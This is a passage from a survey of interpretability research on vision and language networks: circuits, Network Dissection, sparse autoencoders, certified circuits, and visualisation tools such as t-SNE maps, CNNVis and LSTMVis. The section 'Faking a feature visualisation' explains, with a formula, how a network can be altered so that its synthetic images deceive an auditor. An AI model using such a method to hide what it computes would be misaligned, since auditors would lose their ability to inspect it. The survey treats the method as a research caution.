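In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied both single units and the weights between them in InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. One of their main examples is a circuit for dog heads. Over three layers, some units respond to heads facing left and others to heads facing right. Negative weights connect the two groups, so a left-facing head lowers the activation of the units that respond to right-facing heads. Later units have positive weights from both groups and respond to a head facing either way.

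The positions of the weights also make sense. Some units respond to a head together with a neck, and the weights require the head to be on the correct side. A cruder rule that accepted eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement could have worked. Olah and colleagues were surprised by such an orderly arrangement, though not by the number of dog units, since the network was trained to tell breeds apart.

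Units that respond to dogs also appear in their circuit for cars. One unit detects cars by responding to wheels below windows. The next layer has no unit for cars alone and instead spreads the signal over several units that mainly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and believe it lets the network represent more features than it has units. It works as long as dogs and cars don't appear together, which is a fair assumption for photographs of one main object but not for street scenes.

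Polysemantic units, which have several unrelated meanings, make circuits much harder to read. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a unit with five meanings feeds into another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

Later researchers often picked the networks that earlier ones had studied. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski et al., 2020) used InceptionV1 because earlier work had. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale et al., 2020) focused on AlexNet because many others had examined its units. As a result, much of what the field knew about units came from a few networks trained on ImageNet.

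### Network dissection

Describing units by eye is slow, and people may disagree. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated the task with Broden, a collection of images labelled with 1,197 concepts (colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes). Most labels mark individual pixels, so a program can compare the region where a unit is active with the region that shows, say, a dog.

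The program first finds a threshold $T_k$ that unit $k$ exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all the images. It then enlarges the unit's activation map to the size of the label map and keeps the region above the threshold, $M_k(x)$. If $L_c(x)$ is the region labelled with concept $c$, the score is the intersection over union across the whole dataset:

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

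A unit counts as a detector for the concept if the score exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, the unit gets the label with the highest score.

This threshold is far below the 0.5 that the ImageNet competition required of a bounding box, partly because the unit's region is so small. Suppose dogs cover 2% of the pixels and the unit's region covers 0.5%. Even if the unit's whole region lies on dogs, the score is only 0.25. If a fifth of the region lies on dogs, the score is $0.1/(2+0.5-0.1)\approx 0.042$ and the unit passes. That is ten times the overlap expected by chance, but four fifths of the region lies on something else, so calling the unit a "dog detector" overstates how specific it is to dogs. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold alters the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

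Network Dissection compared its program's labels with human descriptions of AlexNet's units. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the program's labels and 91% of the human ones. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The program did worse there because Broden has too few concepts for simple patterns. The method can't find a concept that Broden lacks. Broden has no label for a curve at a particular angle, for instance, so a curve detector gets either no label or a misleading one.

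Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units are worth studying. They applied a random rotation to a layer's 256 activations, which replaced them with 256 mixtures without losing information. The number of different concepts detected fell by 80%. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the method, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) retrained the upper layers of a network on the rotated activations and got 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% without the rotation. So single units match human concepts better than random mixtures do, although the network could do its task about equally well with either.

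### Training on objects or on scenes

Earlier studies of what networks learn had all used ImageNet, so Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, compared AlexNet trained on ImageNet with the same architecture trained on Places. Places is a collection of 2.4 million photographs labelled with 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries.

For each unit, workers on Mechanical Turk looked at the 60 images that activated it most strongly, with the active regions marked, and described in their own words what the images had in common. The researchers also fed both networks about 200,000 images, 48% of them from ImageNet and the rest from a scene collection, and found the 100 images with the highest average activation in each layer.

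| | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on Places |
|---|---|---|
| Examples among the 256 units of the last convolutional layer | 15 for dogs, and several more for parts of dogs | 15 for buildings, 9 for people, 6 for lamps |
| Kinds of unit that were more common | Colours and simple patterns, object parts | Whole objects, scenes |
| ImageNet's share of the top 100 images, second layer | 55% | 47% |
| ImageNet's share of the top 100 images, last hidden layer | 78% | 24% |

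The early layers of both networks responded most strongly to similar images, while the late layers responded to very different ones. *Places* (2016), a longer description of the scene collection, reports the same pattern, with more units responding to the heads of dogs and people in the ImageNet network and more responding to beds, chairs and buildings in the Places network.

The labels seem to have mattered more than what the photographs showed. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues counted how many units in the Places network detected each kind of object. This count correlated at 0.54 with how often the object appears in scenes, but at 0.84 with the number of scene types for which the object was the most useful clue. A bed is a good clue to a bedroom, so a network trained to name rooms benefits from detecting beds, even though nobody labels them.

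Network dissection also found more kinds of detector in networks trained on Places than in those trained on ImageNet. Bau and colleagues attribute this to the many objects in a scene. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports that the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on Places matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

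The difference is probably real, because the workers in 2014, who could choose their own words, also described more units in the Places network as object detectors. But the method of counting may exaggerate it. The method counts distinct concepts, so 15 units for different dogs add only one to the total if Broden labels them all "dog". Many of Broden's labels also come from a dataset of scenes, which may favor a network trained on scenes.

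The number of distinct detectors also depended on the architecture. ResNet had the most, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) and AlexNet. The training task had an effect even within the same architecture. An AlexNet trained to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, since its inputs had no colour.

The most direct evidence comes from Zhou, Bau and colleagues, who took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and continued training it on Places. Of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer, 139 kept their concept and 117 changed. A unit for white dogs became a waterfall detector, and two other dog units came to detect horses and cows. When they retrained a Places network on ImageNet, 135 units kept their concept and several of the others became dog detectors. The changes from ImageNet to Places weren't arbitrary, because in 96 of the 117 units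 the new concept had a similar shape, texture or colour to the old one, as with white dogs and waterfalls, which are both white.

### Curves and edges

Some features appear regardless of the labels. Researchers widely agree that networks trained on photographs learn edge detectors in their first layer. Olah and colleagues propose more generally that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks.

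They call their evidence for this anecdotal. They illustrate two kinds of unit, curve detectors and units that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a version of ResNet. They also report seeing some low-level features like these in models trained on Places. A follow-up article, *Curve Detectors*, reports curve-detecting neurons in every vision model its authors had explored in detail.

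The evidence for what the curve detectors do is much stronger than the evidence for how widely they occur. Olah and colleagues confirmed what they do in InceptionV1 in seven ways. For example, they drew artificial curves, and they rotated photographs until one unit's activation fell and its neighbour's rose. They also built a curve detector from scratch by setting the weights by hand, and it behaved much like the original. They did not run all these tests on each of the other networks, and both training sets consisted of everyday photographs. The evidence therefore suggests that curve detectors commonly form in networks trained on photographs, but it doesn't cover networks trained on X-rays or drawings. Nobody has shown that the dog-head circuit forms in networks trained without pictures of dogs.

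### Testing the images on people

Borowski and colleagues tested whether synthetic images help people predict what will activate a unit. Participants saw reference images that activated a channel of InceptionV1 strongly and others that activated it very weakly. They chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The references were either synthetic or photographs from ImageNet's validation set.

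People chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs, where guessing would give 50%. They were also 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was larger, at 72% against 91%. With a single reference image, the scores were about 65% and 73%. Experts did no better than beginners, and channels that looked especially clear gave only slightly better results than randomly chosen ones.

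The photographs had an advantage, since the test images came from the same dataset. Borowski and colleagues reply that this is the right test because people want explanations of how a network handles real photographs. The result favours Zeiler and Fergus's simpler method, but that method makes explanations more dependent on ImageNet, because photographs can only illustrate what the dataset contains. In principle, synthetic images don't have that limit.

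The test used only photographs from the two extremes of activation, which makes the task easy. Gale and colleagues examined the whole range. In one AlexNet unit, 59 of the 60 most activating photographs showed monarch butterflies, so it would count as a monarch detector if judged only by its top images. But 72 of the 1,241 monarch photographs didn't activate it at all. At the activation threshold that best separated monarchs from everything else, more than 99% of the photographs above the threshold weren't of monarchs.

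That last figure is weaker evidence against the name "monarch detector" than it seems, because only 1 photograph in 581 showed a monarch. A threshold that let through 90% of the monarchs and 10% of the rest would still give a figure of about 98%. The missed monarchs are a stronger reason to doubt the name. Gale and colleagues also examined the units with the highest network dissection scores for "bus" in three networks, two of them trained on scenes. None of these units met the standard used in Zhou and Khosla's study, which requires three quarters of the top images to fit the concept.

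Gale and colleagues also showed volunteers panels of 100 synthetic images per unit and asked whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of the volunteers said yes for 59.3% of the output units, but for 4.3% of units in the last convolutional layer and 3.1% in the layer after it. Volunteers had to answer no if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, so a unit that detected curves would have counted as a failure.

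### Faking a feature visualisation

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) cite these experiments and others led by Roland Zimmermann as evidence that people often struggle to make sense of synthetic images. They also object that the images may not show how a unit responds to photographs at all. To prove this was possible, they altered InceptionV1 so that a unit responded to feathers in photographs while its synthetic image showed a doughnut.

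They trained a small classifier $E$ to output 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image, which it got right 99.49% of the time. Let $F$ be the activation of a feather unit, $D$ that of a doughnut unit and $k$ a very large number. The new unit is

$$A = \max(0,\ F - k(1-E)) + \max(0,\ D - kE)$$

For a photograph, $E=1$, so the second term is zero and $A=F$. For a synthetic image, $E=0$, so the first term is zero and $A=D$. When Geirhos and colleagues did this throughout the last layer, top-1 accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Using another method, they made the synthetic images for all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

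Someone might do this to deceive an auditor, but Geirhos and colleagues think that is rarely plausible. Their more important finding is that, in ordinary networks, synthetic images mostly take a different path through the network than photographs do. If a synthetic image for "cat" shows what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate much the same units in each layer as a photograph of a cat. They also proved that feature visualisation can't be guaranteed to be reliable unless the researcher already knows a lot about the network. They still think the images are useful, and Olah and colleagues never relied on them alone but also checked photographs and weights.

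### Sparse autoencoders

Polysemantic units are the main reason why many researchers no longer treat the single unit as the natural thing to study. *ESSI* (2026), which presents a way to search for concepts in a vision model, calls the readable early layers of Inception "the exception, not the norm". The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activations $x$ as a longer list $z$ in which most entries are zero, and then reconstructs $x$ from it:

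$$z = s(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = Vz + c$$

The function $s$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero, and training adjusts the weights to make $\hat{x}$ close to $x$. Ideally, each entry of $z$ stands for one concept, so a unit that responds to both cats and cars would be split into two features.

According to *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), researchers first used sparse autoencoders widely on language models and only later transferred them to vision. ImageNet therefore can't explain why researchers developed the method for neural networks. The choice of images still affects the results, because the autoencoder learns its features from the network's activations on those images.

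Research on sparse autoencoders faces some of the same problems of evidence as earlier work. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of an aircraft classifier, cites advice from Stevens and colleagues to change a feature and observe the effect, as well as look at the images that activate it most. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), on how interpretable these features are in vision models, cites a workshop paper on whether sparse autoencoders beat random baselines, which is much the same question that Adebayo and colleagues raised about heatmaps.

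### Certified Circuits

Recent work on vision circuits uses ImageNet's labels to define what a circuit is for. To find a crocodile circuit, researchers run crocodile photographs through a network, score each channel's contribution and keep the highest-scoring ones. The result can change when they swap a few photographs. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) make the result more stable by repeating the search on 1,000 random subsets, each leaving out about 60% of the photographs. They keep a channel only if the search selects it in more than 95% of subsets, with a margin for sampling error.

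This comes with a mathematical guarantee. If $p$ is the probability of leaving out each photograph and $\tau$ is the required share of subsets, the decision to keep a channel stays the same after any $r$ additions, removals or substitutions, where

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

With $p=0.6$ and $\tau=0.95$, the fraction is 1.17, so the guarantee covers a change of one photograph. Other settings cover more changes but need more photographs.

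Anani and colleagues found circuits for 100 ImageNet categories in a ResNet-101 and switched off all the other channels. They tested the circuits on ImageNet and on four sets of shifted images, including ImageNet-C, which contains corrupted photographs, and ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that classifiers usually get wrong. The table gives accuracy and, in brackets, the share of channels kept.

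| Test images | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% (70%) | 95% (34%) |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% (40%) | 94% (34%) |
| OOD-CV | 20% | 73% (40%) | 93% (27%) |
| ImageNet-C | 57% | 72% (70%) | 92% (42%) |
| ImageNet-O | 81% | 93% (70%) | 98% (42%) |

Removing two thirds of the channels raises accuracy on ImageNet-A from 7% to 94%, probably because the scoring tests each circuit only on images of its own category. A network that answered "crocodile" to every picture would score 100% on crocodiles. Removing the channels for other animals removes the competing answers, and accuracy fell again when the circuits got too large. The figures also use whichever circuit size scored best on each set of images. Comparing the two kinds of circuit is fairer than comparing a circuit with the full network, but neither comparison tests whether a crocodile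 circuit rejects pictures of lizards.

Certified circuits found separately on ImageNet and on the shifted images generally shared more channels than ordinary circuits did, which is a stronger sign of stability. ImageNet-O was an exception, with highly variable results for both kinds. Anani and colleagues also tested circuits in the language model GPT-2, where certification mainly made them smaller.

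For the category "digital watch", certification kept channels that respond to watch faces and dropped many that respond to hands and wrists. Anani and colleagues regard the dropped channels as spurious. These channels may be irrelevant to what a watch is, but the full network could still be using them. If it is, the certified circuit is a less faithful description of the network, even though it describes the category better. Certification also wouldn't remove every accidental cue. If nearly every photograph of a dumbbell includes an arm, the same will be true in nearly every random subset of those photographs, so certification would probably keep the channels that detect arms.

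## Interactive tools demonstrated on digits, photographs and newspaper text

Feature visualisation and circuits describe a network a few units at a time. From about 2016, visualisation researchers built interactive tools that let a person look over a whole layer and investigate anything odd. Many could in principle take any data, but their makers had to choose something to demonstrate them on. Digits suited scatter plots with a colour for each category especially well.

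### Drawing a layer as a map

A layer of 1,000 units turns each image into a list of 1,000 activations, which is a point in 1,000-dimensional space. Researchers often draw such points on a page using t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), which Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton published in 2008. It is designed to keep near neighbours together and does not preserve all the distances.

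The program first turns the distances between the $n$ original points into probabilities:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\left(-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}, \qquad p_{ij}=\frac{p_{j|i}+p_{i|j}}{2n}$$

Here $p_{j|i}$ is the probability of picking image $j$ in a random draw that strongly favours images close to image $i$. The width $\sigma_i$ determines how quickly this probability falls with distance. The program sets $\sigma_i$ separately for each point so that the perplexity of the distribution equals a number the user chooses, often 30. Researchers use the same measure for language models, but here it counts likely neighbours instead of likely next words.

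The program then places a dot $y_i$ on the page for each image and calculates similar probabilities for the dots:

$$q_{ij}=\frac{\left(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2\right)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}\left(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2\right)^{-1}}$$

It starts from random positions and moves the dots, a little at a time, to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the second set of probabilities departs from the first:

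$$\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{i\neq j}p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

The two formulas for closeness differ because a page has much less room than a space of 1,000 dimensions. With $\sigma_i = 1$, two points 3 apart in the original space have a closeness of 0.011 before division by the total, while dots on the page must be 9.4 apart to get the same value. The map therefore pushes moderately distant points much further apart, which opens up gaps between groups.

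The divergence also penalizes separating true neighbours more than placing distant points close together. If a pair has $p = 0.1$ and the map gives it $q = 0.01$, the pair adds 0.23 to the sum. A pair with $p = 0.01$ and $q = 0.1$ subtracts 0.02 and is penalized only indirectly, because all the $q$'s must add up to 1 and other pairs get less. As a result, a tight cluster on the map usually means something, but the size of a cluster or the width of a gap may not.

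### Digits before and after training

In *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, Rauber, Fadel and colleagues drew t-SNE maps of 2,000 MNIST test images. They used a network with four hidden layers of 1,000 units each, which classified 98.5% of the full test set correctly. They coloured each dot by its digit and scored the map by its neighbourhood hit, the average share of a dot's six nearest neighbours with the same label. With ten equally common digits, a random arrangement would score about 10%. They did the same for SVHN, a set of small colour photographs of house-number digits.

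| What the map shows | MNIST | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 89.1% | not reported |
| Last hidden layer, before training | 83.8% | 20.9% |
| Last hidden layer, after training | 98.4% | 67.0% |

The untrained network's map was only slightly worse than the map of raw pixels, though Rauber and colleagues had expected it to be much worse. Most of the separation between the MNIST digits was already present in the pixels and remained after four layers of random weights, whereas on SVHN training accounted for most of it. A person who saw only the final MNIST map, with its ten distinct clusters, could easily credit the network with all of the separation. Adebayo and colleagues found a similar problem with heatmaps, where random networks also produced pictures that looked right. The remedy in both cases is to show the trained network's result beside an untrained network's.

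The study's most useful finding came from SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. On the SVHN maps, each digit formed two clusters, one for dark digits on a light background and one for light digits on a dark background. Rauber and colleagues guessed that the networks were representing a difference irrelevant to the task, so they replaced every photograph with an image of its edges and retrained. Accuracy rose 4.0 percentage points from 77.4% for the network with four hidden layers, and 0.7 points from 93.8% for a convolutional network. The double clusters disappeared. MNIST could not have led to this finding, because all its digits are ink on blank paper.

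They also made maps of the units, defining the distance between two units as $1-|r|$, where $r$ is the correlation between their activations over the test images. They marked the units that best separated the 8s from other digits. These units were scattered across the map before training but close together afterward, so the network had developed a group of units whose activations rose and fell together on 8s.

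Such pictures are easy to over-interpret. Rauber and colleagues warn that t-SNE may show an outlier from one random starting position but not from another. They add that clear separation implies an easy task, but a task can still be easy when separation is poor. A less careful interpretation appears on a project page at Utrecht University, which describes a picture in which each digit leaves a trail as training proceeds, and the trails spread from a jumbled centre into separate groups. The 4s separate less well than the others, and the page concludes that the network needs more 4s to train on. That may be true, but the network's error rate on 4s would be a more direct test.

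### Removing units from a digit classifier

Rauber and colleagues mapped only fully connected layers, where each unit responds to the whole image. *DeepEyes* (Pezzotti, Höllt and colleagues, 2018) extended the idea to convolutional layers by sampling small image patches, and was fast enough to use while a network was still training. It was meant to help designers, who often choose the number of channels in a layer by trial and error, with trials that can each take days.

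DeepEyes first helps the user decide which layer to look at. For each patch, it divides the channels' activations by their total and calculates the perplexity of the result. If a layer has four channels with activations 8, 0, 0 and 0, the perplexity is 1, because only one channel responds to the patch. If the activations are 2, 2, 2 and 2, the perplexity is 4, because the channels do not distinguish the patch. A histogram shows these values for many patches. Once the histogram stops shifting, the layer has probably finished learning, and the user can open a t-SNE-like map of its patches.

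Pezzotti and colleagues demonstrated the tool on an MNIST network that came with Caffe, a software library. The network had two convolutional layers, with 20 and 50 channels, and two fully connected layers, with 500 and 10 units. After 100 training steps, 10 of the 20 channels in the first layer hardly responded to anything, and several others responded strongly to every patch. The 500-unit layer also had dead and duplicate units. When Pezzotti and colleagues cut the 20 channels to 10 and the 500 units to 100, accuracy stayed at 98.2%.

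They did not compare this with a cut of the same size chosen without the tool. MNIST is such an easy task that a cut like that might not have hurt performance either.

Their medical example, a network that looks for dividing cells in images of tumour tissue, is somewhat better evidence. The map showed that one layer already separated dividing cells from the rest, which suggested that the 100-unit layer was unnecessary. When they connected the last convolutional layer straight to the output, accuracy stayed at 95.9%. The researchers who had built the network, when contacted, said they had reached the same design after several blind modifications. The tool had therefore led to a conclusion that otherwise took trial and error, and had done so on data of practical importance. However, the task had only two categories, which are even easier to distinguish on a coloured map than ten.

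DeepEyes also showed what a network trained on photographs of objects lacked. Pezzotti and colleagues used it to examine an AlexNet that could name 1,000 kinds of object while the network was being retrained to recognise 20 photographic styles, such as "Romantic" and "Vintage". The edge and colour detectors in the first layer suited the new task. In the fifth layer, a growing number of patches activated no channel. Many came from pictures labelled "Geometric Composition", with large areas of plain colour, which had been of little use for learning to name objects. A channel that responded to faces did not help either, since people appear in pictures of many styles. Pezzotti and colleagues suggest that such findings could guide retraining, but they did not test this by retraining the network differently and measuring the gain.

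### From ten categories to a thousand

MNIST's ten digits suit a scatter plot. Ten colours are few enough to tell apart, the categories are about the same size, and the plots look good in print. Anyone can also open an outlier and see why it is there. In one of Rauber and colleagues' examples, a badly written 3 appeared among the 5s, and the network had classified it as a 5.

Both they and Pezzotti and colleagues list the number of categories as a limitation, because a reader cannot distinguish hundreds of colours. On a map of ImageNet, the reader would have to tell 120 dog breeds apart by colour. A sample of 2,000 images from ImageNet's 1,000 categories would also contain only about two per category. With exactly two, each dot would have at most one possible neighbour with its own label, so even a perfect map could not score above 17% on a neighbourhood hit with six neighbours. Matching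 the density of the MNIST maps would take about 200,000 dots, four times the number of images in ImageNet's validation set.

Tools for larger problems therefore combine activations before displaying them. The simplest way is to average each unit's activation over all the images in a category. One of AlexNet's 4,096-unit layers produces about 5.2 billion activations over ImageNet's 1,281,167 training images. Averaging by category leaves 4.1 million. That is still too many to look at, so a tool has to group the units as well or show only a few categories at a time.

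Liu, Shi and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, did both in CNNVis. If there are $m$ categories, they describe unit $u$ by the vector

$$\big(\bar a_u(c_1),\ \bar a_u(c_2),\ \dots,\ \bar a_u(c_m)\big)$$

where $\bar a_u(c)$ is the unit's average activation on images of category $c$. They then cluster units with similar vectors and draw each cluster as a box, filled with the image patches that activate its units most. Lines between boxes stand for bundles of weights, green for positive and red for negative. Summit, a later tool for ImageNet networks, also relies on summaries. According to *CNN Explainer* (2020), which presents a visual introduction to convolutional networks for beginners, Summit summarises what features a network has learned and how they interact to produce its predictions.

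Averaging a unit's responses by category loses information. On SVHN, for example, Rauber and colleagues found a unit that responded to 3s on a light background but not to 3s on a dark one. Its average over all 3s would make it look like a weak detector of 3s in general. In early layers, a channel for small round shapes may respond both to a cat's eyes and to the portholes of a rocket, as Pezzotti and colleagues point out. Its averages for "cat" and "rocket" would be high but wouldn't show that it responds to roundness. Grouping units by category makes most sense near the output, where the network has begun to separate the categories, and it builds the labels into the description of the units.

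### Diagnosing a network that would not train

Liu and colleagues demonstrated CNNVis on CIFAR-10, which is harder to classify than MNIST digits. They had learned little about diagnosis from the digits because a network that classifies nearly all of them correctly leaves little to diagnose.

The CIFAR-10 network had ten convolutional layers and an error rate of 11.3%. When an expert doubled the number of convolutional layers to 20, the error rose to 14.8%. CNNVis showed that nearly all the weights were positive in several consecutive layers. Because the inputs to these layers were never negative, their weighted sums were mostly positive too, and the step that replaces negative sums with zero changed almost nothing. Those layers were therefore close to linear functions. Since a stack of linear functions is itself linear, the expert concluded that some of the extra layers were redundant.

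Training got stuck after another expert changed the network's output function and its measure of error. In CNNVis he saw that most weights were negative and that whole clusters of units had zero activation for every category, with more of these clusters in the higher layers. This explained the failure, because a unit whose weighted sum is always negative outputs zero, and training then doesn't change its weights. He added batch normalisation, which rescales the sums in each layer so that they are no longer mostly negative. The network then trained, and its error fell to 9.4%.

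The diagnosis is convincing because every step follows from how the network computes. The lower error rate is weaker evidence for the tool, since batch normalisation often helps networks with no fault. The expert said he had earlier spent a long time printing debugging information and given up. But he belonged to a team of six, three of whom co-wrote the paper, that had helped design CNNVis over twelve months. Liu and colleagues did not test whether an outsider would have found the fault as quickly.

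### Questions and posts at Facebook

Engineers at Facebook worked with data unlike any of the standard datasets. A single model might take in the text of a post, its photographs and hundreds of numbers about the user. Kahng, Andrews and colleagues (2017), in *ActiVis*, developed a tool for such models with more than 15 of the company's engineers and researchers, and noted that most existing visualisation research dealt with images. Hohman, Kahng and colleagues (2018) made the same observation in *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning*, a survey of the field, but the two papers share authors, so this is not independent confirmation.

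The engineers had test cases they knew well, such as "Let's take a cab", which a model for detecting travel plans ought to recognise. They also wanted to compare groups of their own choosing, such as all the articles on one topic. They rarely wanted to see a whole dataset, so ActiVis lets the user define any subset and averages the activations over it. Let $A$ be a table of activations with a row for each example and a column for each unit. Let $S$ be a table with a row for each example and a column for each subset, containing a 1 where the example belongs to the subset and a 0 elsewhere. The product $S^{\top}A$ adds up the activations for each subset, and dividing by the subset's size gives the averages.

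Suppose three questions activate two units as follows:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Question A (about a location) | 4 | 0 |
| Question B (about a location, begins "What is") | 2 | 0 |
| Question C (about a number, begins "What is") | 0 | 6 |
| Average for questions about a location | 3 | 0 |
| Average for questions that begin "What is" | 1 | 3 |

Both averages include question B. Here an engineer can define a group to test any suspicion about the model, whereas CNNVis takes its groups from the dataset's labels. The amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of examples, and Kahng and colleagues tested it on a dataset of 5 million examples.

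An early version had no scatter plot. Kahng and colleagues considered adding statistics such as each unit's variance, but some researchers at the company warned that summaries could mislead, so the team instead added a t-SNE scatter plot of individual examples. The plot shows a sample of the examples, about 1,000 by default.

Although ActiVis was built for Facebook's own varied data, the published paper demonstrates it mainly on a small public dataset of 5,500 questions labelled with six categories. Confidentiality may be part of the reason. Readers can also easily see that "What is the diameter of a golf ball?" asks for a number. The paper describes three hour-long sessions in which Facebook staff used ActiVis on their own text models. One participant noticed units that never activated and decided to change the training settings, but Kahng and colleagues do not report whether the model improved.

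### Searching newspaper text for similar hidden states

Text does not fit easily on a map of dots, because the activations change with every word. A recurrent language model updates its hidden state $h_t$ after each word and uses it to predict the next one:

$$h_t = \text{RNN}(x_t,\, h_{t-1}), \qquad p(w_{t+1}\mid w_1,\dots,w_t) = \text{softmax}(Wh_t+b)$$

Here $x_t$ is a list of numbers representing the current word, and softmax turns the scores for all vocabulary words into probabilities. Training lowers the model's perplexity but does not explicitly target grammar, so researchers wanted to know whether the hidden state would come to reflect grammar anyway.

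Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016), in *LSTMVis*, built a tool for such questions. (An LSTM, short for long short-term memory, is a recurrent network that is better at retaining information over long stretches.) They first tried overviews of a whole dataset, including maps of the hidden states, and found that these "did little to reveal interpretable patterns on large datasets". The approach that works so well for 2,000 digits failed on text. They started from a single phrase instead:

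1. The user selects a phrase and sets a threshold.
2. The program finds the set $S_1$ of units whose activation stays at or above the threshold throughout the phrase. The user can also require the units to be below it just before or just after.
3. For every other stretch of text, it finds the corresponding set $S_2$.
4. It ranks the stretches by how many units $S_1$ and $S_2$ share, and settles ties in favour of stretches with fewer additional units.
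5. It displays the best 50 matches, coloured by whatever annotations the user has supplied.

For example, suppose units 3, 8 and 20 are on throughout the selected phrase. A stretch with only those units on ranks first, one with unit 41 also on ranks second, and one with only 3 and 8 on ranks third. The ranking doesn't use the annotations, so if the matches turn out to have the same grammatical label, the hidden state may contain something related to that label.

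Strobelt and colleagues trained a model with two layers of 650 units on the Penn Treebank, and used labels that divide part of the same text into noun phrases, verb phrases and other pieces. When they selected "a very marked improvement", all the matches were noun phrases, beginning with a variety of words. When they selected a stretch that began with "has invited", the matches were the beginnings of verb phrases. They then computed $S_1$ for every labelled phrase of more than one word and used principal component analysis to plot the results along the directions in which they varied most. Noun phrases and verb phrases fell into largely separate regions.

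The Treebank made this last step possible because it provided both text for training a language model and expert labels for the same sentences. But the plot does not show that the model had learned grammar, because noun phrases and verb phrases contain different words, and a hidden state that reflected only the last few words would separate them too. Strobelt and colleagues did not plot an untrained network for comparison. They write that the tool can't confirm or reject such a hypothesis and is meant to supply clues.

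They also tried the tool on quite different data. In an artificial language of nested brackets, where they knew the depth at every position, several units switched on at the fourth level. In 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs, single units switched on at the start of a familiar progression and off when it resolved. A genomics researcher used the tool on a model of DNA and noticed that one layer used very few of its units. In text and DNA, single units seldom had a clear meaning. Whether a unit is readable seems to depend a good deal on how regular the data are, so a method that looks for meaningful single units will appear more successful on chords than on newspapers.

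Strobelt and colleagues also put LSTMVis online and recorded how people used it. After 300 days the site had about 19,500 page views. Only about 10% of users tried the demonstration, and most of those kept to the datasets from the introductory video. This is small but direct evidence that people tend to explore the data a tool comes with.

*Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) presents RNNVis, which takes the opposite approach and gives an overview of units and words together. It records how strongly each unit responds to each word and then sorts the units and the words into groups at the same time, a procedure called co-clustering. A made-up example shows the idea:

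| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "he" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| "rose" | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| "she" | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| "fell" | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

Units 1 and 3 are grouped with the pronouns, and units 2 and 4 with the verbs. RNNVis draws each group of units as a "memory chip" and each group of words as a word cloud, and places strongly related groups near each other. Hundreds of units fit on one screen, and the user needs no annotations because users can see what the words in a cloud have in common. However, a table of single words leaves out context, so a unit that responds to "rose" only when it means the flower would look much like one that responds to the word only weakly.

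### What the simplified newspaper text leaves out

Strobelt and colleagues followed a standard model design for the simplified Treebank and probably used that text, which has no punctuation, capitals or digits. They found that single units in text are hard to interpret, but mention a few exceptions: units for quotation marks, brackets and commas. If they did use the simplified Treebank, those units must have come from models trained on other text.

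Andrej Karpathy and colleagues had made such units famous in 2015, in a study of recurrent networks that predict one character at a time. They trained the networks on Tolstoy's *War and Peace* and the source code of the Linux operating system, both with punctuation intact. One unit switched on at an opening quotation mark and stayed on until the closing one. Quotation marks are a good test of memory because the network has to retain one fact over a long stretch of text, and anyone can see whether the unit is right.

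Researchers could not have found that unit in a network trained on the simplified Treebank, nor a unit for capitalised names or one that distinguishes years from prices. If they had searched, they might have concluded that recurrent networks don't develop such units, when the cause was a 2010 decision about how to clean the text. The cleaning left the order of common words, which suits the study of phrases and parts of speech. The Treebank's labels also encouraged researchers to study these.

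### After recurrent networks

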